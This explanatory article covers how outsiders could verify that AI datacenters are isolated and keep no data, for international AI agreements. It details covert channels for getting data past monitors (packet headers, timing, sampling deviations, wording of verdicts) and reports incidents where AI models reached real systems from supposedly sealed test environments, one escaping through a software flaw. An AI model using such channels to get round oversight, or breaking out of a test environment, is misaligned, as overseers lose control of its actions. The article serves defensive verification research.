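# Air-gapped datacenters without persistent storage, and whether their isolation can be verified

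## What is claimed, and who must be convinced

An air-gapped datacenter has no physical or automated connection to any outside network. Some operators also remove the disks, so that the machines lose their working data when the power goes off. Intelligence agencies have long kept secrets in isolated rooms with some confidence, because they run the rooms themselves or trust whoever does. It is harder for someone who relies on the isolation but distrusts the people running the machines to check that no data gets out or stays behind. Researchers have taken up this problem in the past few years mainly because governments that agreed to limit or test each other's AI systems would need to solve it.

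Suppose that such an agreement obliges an AI company to let inspectors from a rival state test its most capable model. The company's main secret is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, because anyone with a copy can run the model. The inspectors refuse to test on the company's computers, which the company could rig to run a tamer model. They instead bring a small cluster of servers to a locked room on the company's site, and the company has to load its weights onto these machines. It first wants proof that only the agreed test result will leave the room and that nothing will stay in the machines afterwards. The inspectors also have to keep their test prompts secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists the evaluator's prompts alongside the developer's weights as things that a secure evaluation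 must protect.

This inspection is hypothetical, but China and the United States did agree in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues described several methods, of varying maturity, that the two countries could use to check each other's AI commitments. They called for further research and testing before anyone relies on these methods.

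### The two claims

The claim of no outside communication can be taken to mean that, while confidential data is in the facility, information about it leaves only through the agreed outputs or at a rate below a stated limit. The limit is above zero because every running machine draws current and gives off heat, sound and radio waves, and no instrument can show that these carry exactly zero information.

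The claim of no retention is that from some later point, usually the end of a session, no device that was inside the boundary holds the data in a form that anyone could recover with a stated level of effort.

Neither claim is much use without the other. Hardware eventually leaves a building for repair, for resale or because its owner wants it back. In the example, the inspectors take their servers home, and if the weights are still on the servers, they can be stolen then, even if the room was perfectly sealed. Erasing the servers does not help if a copy has already gone out over a cable.

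The claims also interact through time, since the amount that can leak is the rate multiplied by how long the data is there. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a study from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a useful figure. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, comes to 560 billion bits, and a hidden channel of 5,000 bits per second would need more than three years to carry it. If the operator truly erases the weights after an eight-hour session, the same channel has carried about 18 megabytes, or one part in four thousand. If a copy stays in a machine that keeps running, the thief has the three years. (Repeated sessions add up as well, if each one leaks a different part.)

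### What is inside an AI datacenter

Most of the computing in an AI datacenter happens on accelerators, chips built for doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Many are graphics processors; others, such as Google's TPUs, are built specifically for AI. Each has its own high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor, which holds the model's weights while the model runs. Accelerators sit in host servers, often eight to a server. Each server also has an ordinary processor, a larger and slower pool of working memory called DRAM, and usually some solid-state drives. It also has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the server remotely. The controller is easy to overlook, but an inspection that left it out would miss a computer that runs its own software, often has its own network port, and works even when the main processor is off.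 Larger storage systems elsewhere in the building hold training data and saved copies of models.

Several networks join these parts. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya separates the frontend network from the compute and storage networks behind it. The frontend carries incoming requests, outgoing answers, file transfers, and the commands that coordinate the work. The compute network carries intermediate arrays of numbers between accelerators at far higher rates, and those arrays mean little on their own. Cankaya would therefore leave the fast internal traffic alone by default and monitor the frontend link where it crosses the boundary. If a cluster only runs finished models, the boundary can be drawn around a group of just a few hundred accelerators. Monitoring training requires a larger boundary, perhaps around the whole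 cluster, or additional taps on the faster networks. Links to the outside include the frontend connection, any remote line to the management controllers, and the power cables and cooling pipes, which are not meant to carry data.

Volatile memory, such as high-bandwidth memory and DRAM, loses its contents without power. Non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents, includes solid-state drives, hard disks, and the small flash chips that store the start-up software of servers, network cards and management controllers. In practice, a datacenter "without persistent storage" is one without drives. Removing the drives eliminates most of the places where a model could survive a power cut, but the flash chips remain.

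### Two settings, with the parties reversed

The operator is whoever runs the facility whose isolation is in question, and the relying party is whoever must be convinced of that isolation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes two more terms from computer security. A prover tries to show that it has followed the rules, and a verifier checks. In a treaty between equals, each state would probably be both prover and verifier, as Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The relying party may be the prover or the verifier, depending on the facility.

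The first case is a monitored cluster, a working AI cluster that the prover owns and operates. The relying party is the verifier, who fears that the prover will run forbidden work on the cluster and get the results out unseen. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a link, for all the information-carrying wires between such a cluster and the outside world. The taps send the verifier only hashes, short fingerprints that commit the prover to the data without revealing it. The verifier can later pick some of the hashes and demand that the prover submit the matching traffic for examination. Retention matters indirectly, because a busy cluster has to store a lot of data and the verifier worries that undeclared results will be stored inside and sent out later.

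The examination needs a place of its own. The prover will not send customers' conversations and model weights to a rival, and the verifier will not take the prover's word for what the records contain. In Cankaya's design the records go into a small isolated group of machines inside the prover's datacenter, perhaps only three racks. One set of machines is trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each repeats a random sample of the recorded work, and a verdict comes out only if they agree. This is an audit facility, and the inspectors' locked room in the opening example is another. Here the dangerous machines are the verifier's, because they handle the prover's secrets in readable form, and the prover becomes the relying party. (The verifier still has to trust the verdict, which is a question about honest computation more than about isolation.)

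The change of sides alters how much leakage each party can tolerate. For a monitored cluster, MIRI argues for tolerating a few thousand bits per second because such rates are useless for training one model across several sites and "borderline useless" for running one covertly in pieces. Cankaya writes that in the audit facility, even a single-digit number of bits could matter. That is plausible, since one bit can answer a yes-or-no question about a secret. However, the audit facility has only three racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole datacenter.

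The data rate tolerated for monitored clusters looks less safe if the leaked data is text. Five thousand bits per second is 625 bytes, or about a hundred English words, per second. A channel that would take years to transmit a model could transmit everything a covert user asked the model to write. Whether a rate is acceptable therefore depends on the violation, and Cankaya leaves open how much covert use would be consequential.

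A third motive for the same equipment needs no treaty: a company may want to stop thieves from copying its model weights. Because the weights of a leading model run to hundreds of gigabytes or more, a cap on outgoing traffic slows the theft, and Anthropic includes such limits in its ASL-3 security measures, according to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. In this case the operator is also the relying party. Protecting weights also matters for a treaty if a state must show that it monitors every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to do this is to keep the weights at a few monitored sites, with security that holds even against the developer's own staff.

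### Grades of assurance

The weakest assurance is a vendor's statement that its facility is isolated and retains no data. The statement may well be true, and it may be enough for a customer with a contract that a court can enforce. Outside testing of AI models has relied on similar assurances, and Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that it depended almost entirely on trust that developers were not acting as adversaries.

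Accreditation is stronger. An authority the operator trusts inspects the facility against a written standard and formally approves it, as governments do for rooms that hold classified material and for the classified clouds some of their agencies use. The United States has detailed standards for such rooms, known as SCIFs, and, under the name TEMPEST, for stray electronic emissions from equipment. But as Cankaya points out, these standards assume a defender guarding a secret inside a perimeter, and so an operator who wants the isolation to hold. In a monitored cluster, the operator is the one suspected of smuggling. A rival state also has little reason to accept a certificate from the operator's own government.

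The remaining case is verification by a party that distrusts the operator. This party needs evidence that holds up even if the operator lies, but it still needs the operator's cooperation to get inside. Scher and Thiergart write that outside evaluations will require developers' "participation, but not necessarily honesty". According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's design, rivals can agree to physical inspection but will probably never agree on a chip that both of them trust. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the Scher and Thiergart report also cautions that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Most of the designs therefore rely mainly on walls, cables and guards.

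Verification of this kind would be hopeless if it had to stop every conceivable attack. Its proponents assume a covert adversary instead: one who cheats only if unlikely to be caught. The idea comes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. In the version that Cankaya uses, cheating does not pay when

q × C > G

where q is the probability of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain. An open attacker can try again after each failure, while a covert one has lost after the first. Random checks then go a long way. If a fraction p of the prover's records is false, and each check exposes a false record when it meets one, then n random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three hundred checks have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a prover who falsifies one record in a hundred, however large the cluster is.

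The assumption has weaknesses. A cheat can rehearse on a replica of the equipment until the attack works reliably. If an alarm goes off, the accused can blame a software bug or a cosmic ray, which lowers the effective penalty for getting caught. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate such cases. The audit facility has a further problem because a state that steals a leading model's weights keeps them whatever happens to the agreement, so G may be too large for any realistic penalty to outweigh. Deterrence seems better suited to the monitored cluster, where a violation has to go on for some time to be worth much.

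### Six premises

The case that an outsider can verify both claims comes down to six premises.

1. Every intended link is known to the relying party and carries only agreed data. Cankaya assumes that the prover can reach a monitored group of servers only through the tapped link, and wants nearly all outgoing traffic to be something a checker can recompute. One overlooked management port would break the premise.
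2. Leakage by any other path stays below a stated rate. The paths in question are covert channels, which carry information although nobody built them for it: radio emission, power draw, or the exact timing of permitted messages.
3. The relying party knows every place where data can persist, down to the flash chips on the network cards.
4. The operator empties all of those places, and the relying party has better evidence of it than the operator's say-so.
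5. The hardware is what the operator declared, with no hidden transmitter, extra memory or altered chip.
6. All of this stays true between checks, and people carry nothing out.

The claim holds only if every premise holds. Baker and colleagues argue that any verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a prover who wants to avoid detection will attack the part least likely to expose it. Small violations can also add up across several parts, so the scheme can be slightly weaker than its weakest part.

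How hard the premises are to establish also depends on who must establish them. For a monitored cluster, the verifier must establish all six in a large building that its rival owns, staffs and may have designed with cheating in mind. For an audit facility, the prover can check doors, cables and guards more easily because the room is small and on the prover's own ground, but the fifth premise is harder to establish because some of the machines come from its rival.

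## No outside connection: air gaps, one-way links and monitored gateways

The first of these premises concerns deliberate links to the outside. The simplest way for an operator to meet it is to have none. Few datacenters can work that way, because data has to get in and results have to get out, so the relying party has to ask which links remain and what can pass through them.

### What counts as an air gap

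NIST, the US standards institute whose security guidance American agencies follow, takes its definition of an air gap from Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007). Two systems have an air gap between them if they are not physically connected and no logical connection between them is automated, so that "data is transferred through the interface only manually, under human control". The glossary's example is a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another.

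NIST's ban on automated transfer matters as much as its ban on a physical connection. Around 2001, vendors sold switching devices that passed data between two networks and called them air gaps. One reviewer defended the name for a product that disconnected the two sides in hardware. Aleph One (2001), in *Air gap technologies*, called this ridiculous and thought it unimportant whether a physical gap existed. Aleph One was right by NIST's definition, because a switch that passes data by itself is an automated connection, no matter how briefly the wires touch.

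The definition is less clear about radio, since two computers on the same wireless network have no cable between them. In 2022 an industry group that sets rules for issuers of website certificates discussed adding the words "or wirelessly" (quoted in Josefowitz, 2022, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*). The addition seems necessary for any facility that has to convince a suspicious outsider that it is isolated.

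An air gap in this sense does not limit how much data people can carry across it. A 28-terabyte hard disk can hold 28 copies of a one-terabyte model, and a person can carry it out of the building in a coat pocket. Several other arrangements are also called isolation, and they differ in what data can cross without anyone carrying it.

| Arrangement | What can cross automatically | What the isolation depends on |
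|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Whatever the rules permit, usually in both directions | Software and its settings |
| Private network | Anything, between the network's own sites | Encryption, or cables that nobody else uses |
| Bandwidth-capped link | Anything, but slowly | The device that enforces the cap, and the time available |
| Data diode | Anything, in one direction | The physical construction of one link |
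| Air gap | Nothing | The absence of any other link, and control over people and media |

Commercial usage is often looser. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and describes the last two as more practical but less secure. A logical gap depends on software settings, so in the table's terms it is closer to a firewall. Mattermost's *What Is an Air-Gapped Network?*, however, reserves the term for a network without any gateway.

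### An "air-gapped" network with several sites

Serious security work also uses the term "air-gapped" broadly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting the most valuable AI models. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a grade that the RAND Corporation proposed for defences that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft prohibits connections from the SL5 network to any external network, but the SL5 network itself may include several datacenters and remote offices joined by encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

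Whether this is an air gap depends on who owns the cable between the sites. If the operator has its own fibre, the sites form one large system with no outside connection. If it rents capacity from a telecoms company, that company's equipment is physically connected to the network and forwards its traffic automatically. Encryption then keeps the data secret, but the arrangement is a private network rather than an air gap. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) lists training across several datacenters as a threat because it relies on public high-speed networks.

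Encrypted links between sites also keep the relying party from reading the traffic, which is a problem if it distrusts the operator. An operator that holds the keys at both ends can send anything from one site to the other, and then out of whichever site has the weaker controls.

Inside the SL5 network, the machines that handle model weights are in smaller zones called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave must fit in a single facility and may not connect directly to another enclave over a network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped too, but they don't meet NIST's definition because approved code enters and model outputs leave over the network.

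A cap can still protect weights well, and Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation set the figure. They assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. To keep the outputs small, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and combining results inside the enclave. The cap does little for the research ideas and software that the draft is also meant to protect, because text needs so little bandwidth.

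Like the SCIF standards, the SL5 draft assumes that the operator wants the isolation to hold. The organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility. A rival would need to confirm for itself that the cap was in place and that no other link bypassed it.

### Links that people forget

Going around a guarded link is often easier than defeating it. The most likely routes are through equipment that people don't usually think of as part of the network.

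- Management controllers are easy to leave out even on paper. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, omits their network from the diagrams of where to place monitoring devices, for simplicity. A real inspection would have to put it back.
- Servers have network ports on the motherboard that may be unused, and anyone with access can plug a network adapter into a USB socket.
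- Wireless parts turn up in laptops, sensors and ordinary office equipment. The SL5 draft requires staff to remove or disable them physically, and also bans cameras and microphones from the protected rooms.
- Cooling plant, power meters and fire alarms often report to a maintenance firm over a connection of their own. Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves building, power and cooling systems to a related project.
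- Technicians bring laptops to diagnose faults. A laptop that was online yesterday can collect data today and go online again tomorrow.
- Software updates have to arrive on some medium, and a drive that carries an update in can carry data out.

The last two routes can fully satisfy NIST's definition, since a person moves the data by hand. The SL5 draft requires incoming data to stay in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening, but this screening is meant to catch malicious material. To stop leaks, the operator could keep all incoming media on site permanently or destroy them there.

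### Isolation that nobody had tested

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that some of its supposedly sealed test environments had been open to the internet. The evaluation firm Irregular had built them to measure how well Claude models could break into computers. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected, and that in a few runs the models gained access to real organisations' systems.

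Neither company noticed at the time. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, which prompted Anthropic to start searching its old records two days later. It found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had not detected anything either.

In August, while assembling records for an outside review, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, so the fault had existed in some form for about half a year, even though Anthropic had good reason to want the isolation to work. A much wider scan of about 481 million records then found no further cases of similar severity.

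A simple test could have found the open path. Before each session, a program on every machine tries to contact an outside server that the testers control, using every protocol the machine supports, while a recorder at the boundary logs anything that gets through. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking all internet paths beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now wants testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to have the model under test look for ways out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

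In OpenAI's case, a check for open connections could have found nothing, because the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. A physical gap would have stopped both kinds of failure. The SL5 draft includes a NIST requirement to test whether data can get out, but it sets no frequency for the tests. A connection test also only covers the moment when it runs, so an operator who wants to cheat can pass it and plug in a cable afterward.

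### Data diodes

A data diode uses hardware, rather than a rule, to make data flow in only one direction. In the usual design, a light source on the sending side shines into an optical fibre, and a light sensor on the receiving side turns the flashes back into data. Because the receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no sensor, even an attacker who controls all the software at both ends cannot send data backwards through the fibre.

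Most internet protocols do not work over a one-way link because they need replies. The receiver normally confirms each piece of data, and the sender repeats any piece that is not confirmed. Diode systems therefore put a computer on each side that imitates the other end of the connection. Because the sending computer gets no confirmation that a file arrived, it adds redundant data so that the receiver can repair small losses, and it may transmit everything more than once.

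Manufacturers can have diodes certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which licensed laboratories examine a product against a written list of security claims. Its assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and the highest requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design. Very few products reach EAL7, but a diode has a good chance because its central claim is so simple. The Dutch company Fox-IT has obtained a certificate at that level. However, a certificate applies to a design and does not show that the box in a particular rack matches it, or that there is no second cable behind the box. A rival would learn more by opening the box and checking for a light source that should not be there.

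The best-known regulated use of one-way links is in nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power reactor operators to protect the computers used for safety and security against cyberattack. Its Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes an acceptable way to do this, in which the plant arranges its networks in levels and data flows only outward from the two most protected levels. A diode can enforce this, so that engineers in the office can read temperatures and pressures from the reactor systems but nobody can send commands back along the same path. Mattermost describes diodes that stop traffic from entering isolated networks in power grids and other industrial systems.

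To keep the prover's records confidential, an audit facility would use a diode that lets data in but not out. This would suit the inspectors' locked room well, since the company could load its weights without opening a path out through the diode. The verdict would need another way out, perhaps a light that a person reads and writes down. A monitored cluster that answers customers' questions needs traffic in both directions, so a diode cannot replace its main link.

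### Network taps

The alternative is to keep the two-way link and record the traffic with a network tap, which can be passive or active. A passive tap is an optical splitter, a piece of glass that diverts part of the light from one fibre into another. It needs no power or software and cannot alter the signal except by weakening it. An active tap receives each packet, the unit in which networks send data, and retransmits it, so it can change the packet.

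Cankaya estimates that taps between a datacenter and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the datacenter's price. The internal links carry far more data, and optical taps on them would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Copper cables inside racks are harder still to tap because nobody can split an electrical signal passively at those speeds. A tap would have to go into the switch chips or into signal-boosting devices along the cable, with the manufacturer's help. Stock exchanges, including Germany's, already record their outer links, using fast programmable taps to timestamp trading traffic.

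In principle, recording the outer link is enough, because if no other path exists, the prover's instructions to its accelerators and everything it learns from them must cross the edge of the datacenter. However, a recording can miss information that the sender has hidden in the form of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device to remove this hidden information.

### How the Secure Gateway Device works

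Customer traffic arrives at the datacenter encrypted, and a gateway at the entrance decrypts it. The Secure Gateway Device sits just inside, between that gateway and the internal network, where it can read the packets. A large site would probably use many of these devices, each serving a few thousand chips. If the internal traffic is also encrypted, the device records it in encrypted form, and the prover has to keep the keys so that a checker can decrypt it later.

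A packet consists of a payload, such as a piece of an answer, and headers that tell the network how to deliver it. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so a cheat can hide a message in them. For example, when a computer opens a connection, it picks a port number to label its own end. A customer who picks port 5000 for a zero and 5001 for a one sends one hidden bit per connection. At a thousand connections per second, that is about ten megabytes a day. When the datacenter opens a connection, it typically chooses among some 28,000 ports, so each choice can carry nearly 15 hidden bits.

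The device therefore overwrites these fields. It can fill some by a fixed rule, such as setting all padding to zeros. Others have to stay unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess them could hijack the connection, so the device needs random numbers for these. If the prover supplied the numbers, it could hide messages in them, and if the verifier supplied them, it could do the same to get information out of the building.

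The prover and the verifier therefore produce the numbers together, each contributing a number generator. Each generator first commits to a list of numbers, in effect handing over a sealed copy, and then both reveal their lists. The device combines the lists bit by bit, writing a one wherever they differ. The combined list is random as long as at least one of the two lists is, and neither party can steer it because both commit before seeing the other's list. The generators do this in bulk ahead of time, and the device uses the numbers strictly in order. It also keeps a table of the original values so that it can route replies back.

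A server could also encode a message in the timing of its packets, for example by sending two close together for a zero and leaving a pause for a one. To prevent this, the device holds all packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule. It also generates a new light signal, which removes anything encoded in the shape of the original.

To record the traffic, a processor that the verifier relies on hashes the payloads, either packet by packet or in groups, and sends only the hashes to the verifier along a separate fibre. A compromised processor could add stolen data to this stream, so an optical splitter on the fibre gives the prover a copy of everything that leaves. The prover knows its own traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and compare. It also runs a small device that re-times the hashes, in case the processor encodes data in the pauses between them. The verifier has a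 splitter behind that device to check whether the prover has tampered with the hashes. Both sides also know the agreed random numbers and can use their own taps to confirm that the gateway wrote the right ones into the headers.

This mutual watching is the design's main attraction. The two parties do not need a chip they both trust, only splitters and fibres whose behaviour follows from optics. Each suspect component has an observer who would notice if it misbehaved, at least in the data it sends.

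A hash can reveal the data behind it if that data is easy to guess. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each packet contained one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and look up the token in each packet. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single fast chip could recover meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing packets in larger groups, and guessing is infeasible when each hash covers a hundred packets.

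### From a hash to a challenge

Later, the verifier picks a hash and challenges the prover to account for it. Suppose each hash covers 150 one-token packets, and two customers' questions produced answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The prover looks this up in its records and sends both questions and both answers to the audit facility. The machines there run the model again, rebuild the 150 packets and hash them. If the new hash matches the old one and the recomputed answers match those the prover sent, that is good evidence that the traffic was what the prover declared.

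The prover has to keep every payload for as long as the agreement allows challenges. Cankaya and colleagues estimate an upper limit of about 1,260 petabytes a year for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators running at full capacity. The disks would cost about €22.5 million at early-2026 prices, less than one per cent of the cost of such a datacenter, and sensible data management could reduce the volume by orders of magnitude. The servers in a monitored cluster can still be diskless, but the prover needs a large archive somewhere.

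### What can still get past the gateway

The largest remaining channel is the model's answers. A language model usually picks each token at random from several likely candidates. If the prover has to declare the random numbers used for these choices, a checker can reproduce the choices almost exactly. Small rounding differences between two honest runs can occasionally change a choice, so the checker has to accept some deviations, and a dishonest prover can use them to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 million bits per second, so a one-terabyte model could be sent out in under three days.

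That rate is a worst case, in which the cluster is fully busy and the cheat controls every answer, but it is thousands of times the few thousand bits per second that MIRI would tolerate. Making the computation exactly repeatable would fix this, because the checker would no longer have to accept any deviation. Cankaya and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has published software that does this for a leading model, supposedly with little loss of speed. The leak may therefore be temporary, but a gateway would not close it until the servers run such software.

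The other outgoing channels are much smaller. If the device releases packets in batches every hundredth of a second, a cheat can leak about 19 bits each time by varying the number of packets in a batch. Changing the order of packets from different connections could leak far more. Fixing both the number and the order leaves only the opening and closing of connections as a signal in this channel. A cheat can also fake a hardware failure and choose the token at which an answer breaks off, which leaks around a thousand bits per day at normal failure rates.

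Traffic into the datacenter can carry hidden instructions, because customers may write whatever they like and nobody can tell whether an odd phrase in a question is one. The device records inputs but does not limit what they can conceal. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a future version might reword inputs without changing their meaning, though this could make the service worse. For now, a prover could send instructions for a forbidden job into the cluster, and the defence would depend on keeping the results from getting out. That works for a large result, such as a newly trained model, but is much weaker when the result fits into a few hundred bits.

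The device also cannot stop data that bypasses it through a forgotten cable, a radio signal or a drive in someone's pocket, so the design relies on physical monitoring of the whole site. No one has yet built the complete device. Each of its functions has worked in other products, and researchers have rewritten headers at 100 billion bits per second, but Cankaya and colleagues' simulation ran at only about 39 million bits per second.

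### Hiding all variation in the traffic

A stricter defence against timing channels is to make the traffic look the same whatever the computers are doing. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for companies that process confidential data on rented cloud machines. These companies worry that malicious code in the large stack of AI software will signal their data to somebody watching the network.

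Each server's only network connection is a programmable card with its own processor and memory. The card sends encrypted packets of the same size at fixed intervals. If the server has nothing to send, the card sends dummy packets, which look the same as real ones from outside. Connections stay open for the whole session, so opening and closing them cannot carry a message either.

The harder part was stopping the server from influencing the card indirectly. An ordinary network card reads outgoing data from the server's main memory. Malicious code can change the timing of legitimate packets by flooding that memory with requests, which slows the card down. In IOValve, the card first copies the data into its own memory, which the server cannot reach, and transmits from there. If congestion delays the copying, the card sends a dummy packet on time instead.

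Under the fixed schedule, fine-tuning two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model took 2.1 to 4.1 per cent longer, and the top speed for generating text in batches fell by 1.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues say the slowdown was small because AI servers exchange data in a regular rhythm, which needs little padding. A service whose customers come and go would fit the schedule less well.

IOValve assumes, however, that the cloud company's hardware and physical security are sound, and it treats an extra network card as a physical attack outside its scope. In their tests, the researchers left the motherboard's network ports unplugged and wired the management controller to the guarding card. The system protects against someone watching the network traffic but does not restrict what the intended recipient gets. In a monitored cluster, the recipient is the suspect, and uniform encrypted packets would hide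 any prohibited data from the verifier. An audit facility could use the technique more safely if the prover controlled the card and the packets contained only the agreed verdict.

### How many challenges are enough

The verifier cannot repeat all of a cluster's work, so it has to sample. If a share p of the records is false, k random challenges all land on genuine ones with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives

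detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues consider a prover that falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records and faces 3,200 challenges. The chance that every challenge misses a falsified record is (0.999)³²⁰⁰, or about 0.04, so the verifier catches the prover with a probability of 96 per cent. Generally, 95 per cent certainty takes about 3/p challenges, where p is the fraction of records falsified. The prover must not be able to predict which records the verifier will pick, and the hashes prevent it from replacing a record once it knows.

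By this formula, the challenges are much more likely to catch habitual cheating than a single theft. A cluster of 100,000 busy accelerators sends out about 40 gigabytes per second on the paper's generous assumptions. To smuggle out one terabyte over a year, the prover would have to falsify fewer than one record in a million. If the verifier spreads 3,200 challenges over that year, its chance of hitting a falsified record is about a quarter of one per cent. With 3,200 challenges every day, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a theft of the same size completed within one day. The verifier should therefore decide how many bytes it can accept missing, and over what period, before it sets the number of challenges.

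Any tolerance in the checking further lowers the odds of detection. If a challenge exposes a false record only with probability s, p × s replaces p in the formula. For a message hidden entirely within the permitted rounding differences, s is close to zero, so more sampling would not help much.

### How much a verdict can reveal

In the audit facility, a machine supplied by the verifier could be built to leak the prover's secrets through the result. The prover can strictly limit this leak if the result has a fixed form. N yes-or-no verdicts have 2ᴺ possible combinations, so they reveal at most N bits, however the machine encodes its message and however the verifier chooses its questions. A facility that issued one verdict a day would leak at most 365 bits in a year, too few to reveal any model but enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key.

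The prover can lower the limit by asking for less detail. If the facility reports pass or fail for each of 3,200 challenges, it can leak 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. If it reports only the number of failures, it can leak at most about 12 bits, and a single verdict on the whole batch can leak at most one bit. Cankaya works with a leakage budget of a few bits, so only the coarser reports fit within it.

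The limit also depends on how the verdict is delivered. If a verdict can come early or late, its timing can also carry information, so the facility should release it at a set time. A missing verdict counts as a third possible value and raises the maximum from one bit to about 1.6 bits.

Inspectors will want to know more when something fails. A written finding has no fixed number of possible values unless the rules limit its length and wording, so without such rules the bound no longer holds. The prover could read the text before it leaves and remove anything confidential, but it could not see bits hidden in the choice of words. A report with a hundred places where two synonyms would do equally well can carry a hundred hidden bits. A numbered list of standard findings is safer, because with 64 entries each finding reveals at most six bits. However, the inspectors would have to foresee what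 they might find, and put anything unusual in the nearest category.

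## Leakage that needs no network connection

A gateway or a fixed-form verdict limits only the data that leaves through links built to carry it. Software can also encode data in a machine's radio waves, heat, sound or power draw for a nearby receiver to read, so data can still leak after every cable is unplugged. In *Mind The Gap*, Guri (2024) groups these channels into electromagnetic, electrical, optical, thermal and acoustic. The real breaches of isolated networks that Guri describes relied mostly on infected USB drives and insiders, and the evidence for the physical channels comes mainly from laboratories.

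Some leakage is accidental, and engineers usually call such a leak a side channel. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Labs found that their encryption devices revealed message patterns through stray electromagnetic signals, according to the Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*. TEMPEST countermeasures against such signals are mainly distance, shielding and filters. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against people who measure side channels, and secret chip designs make the hardware hard for outsiders to study.

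### How fast the channels are

Ordinary computers transmit data slowly through most channels other than radio. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) lists published rates ranging from 1–8 bits per hour by heat to 1,000 bits per second through the mains current. MIRI's May 2026 survey of side channels cites an experiment in which standard computer parts sent 300,000 bits per second by radio at very close range and 100,000 through a 15-centimetre concrete wall.

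An operator that owns the building can also install equipment made to leak data. The rates below are order-of-magnitude figures from MIRI's survey.

| Channel | Highest rates reported or estimated, in bits per second | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Hundreds of thousands, even from standard parts | Metal enclosure, jamming |
| Power cables | Millions | Filters, added noise |
| Sound in air | Hundreds of thousands, over a few metres | Metal panels, bends in air ducts |
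| Sound in metal and concrete | Millions | Air between racks, vibration-damping supports |
| Cooling water | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Grounding, a break in the water column |
| Hidden optical fibre | Millions or more | Physical search |
| Slow magnetic fields | About a hundred | None, because the rate is so low |

Some of these figures overstate what an attacker could do in practice. The fastest transmission by sound through a solid, about 17 million bits per second, crossed only six centimetres of steel and used carefully prepared contacts on clean, flat surfaces. For cooling water, MIRI found few good experiments and relied partly on its own estimates. It also argues that the number of physical channels is finite and that a defender can cover them all. MIRI admits that this is a strong claim and asks readers to look for channels missing from its list.

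### Signal, noise and shielding

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data reliably:

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal power at the receiver divided by the noise power there. Slow magnetic fields can pass through metal, but their low frequency limits B, so C stays small. For the other channels, the defender has to lower the SNR. Shields and filters weaken the signal, and a jammer adds noise.

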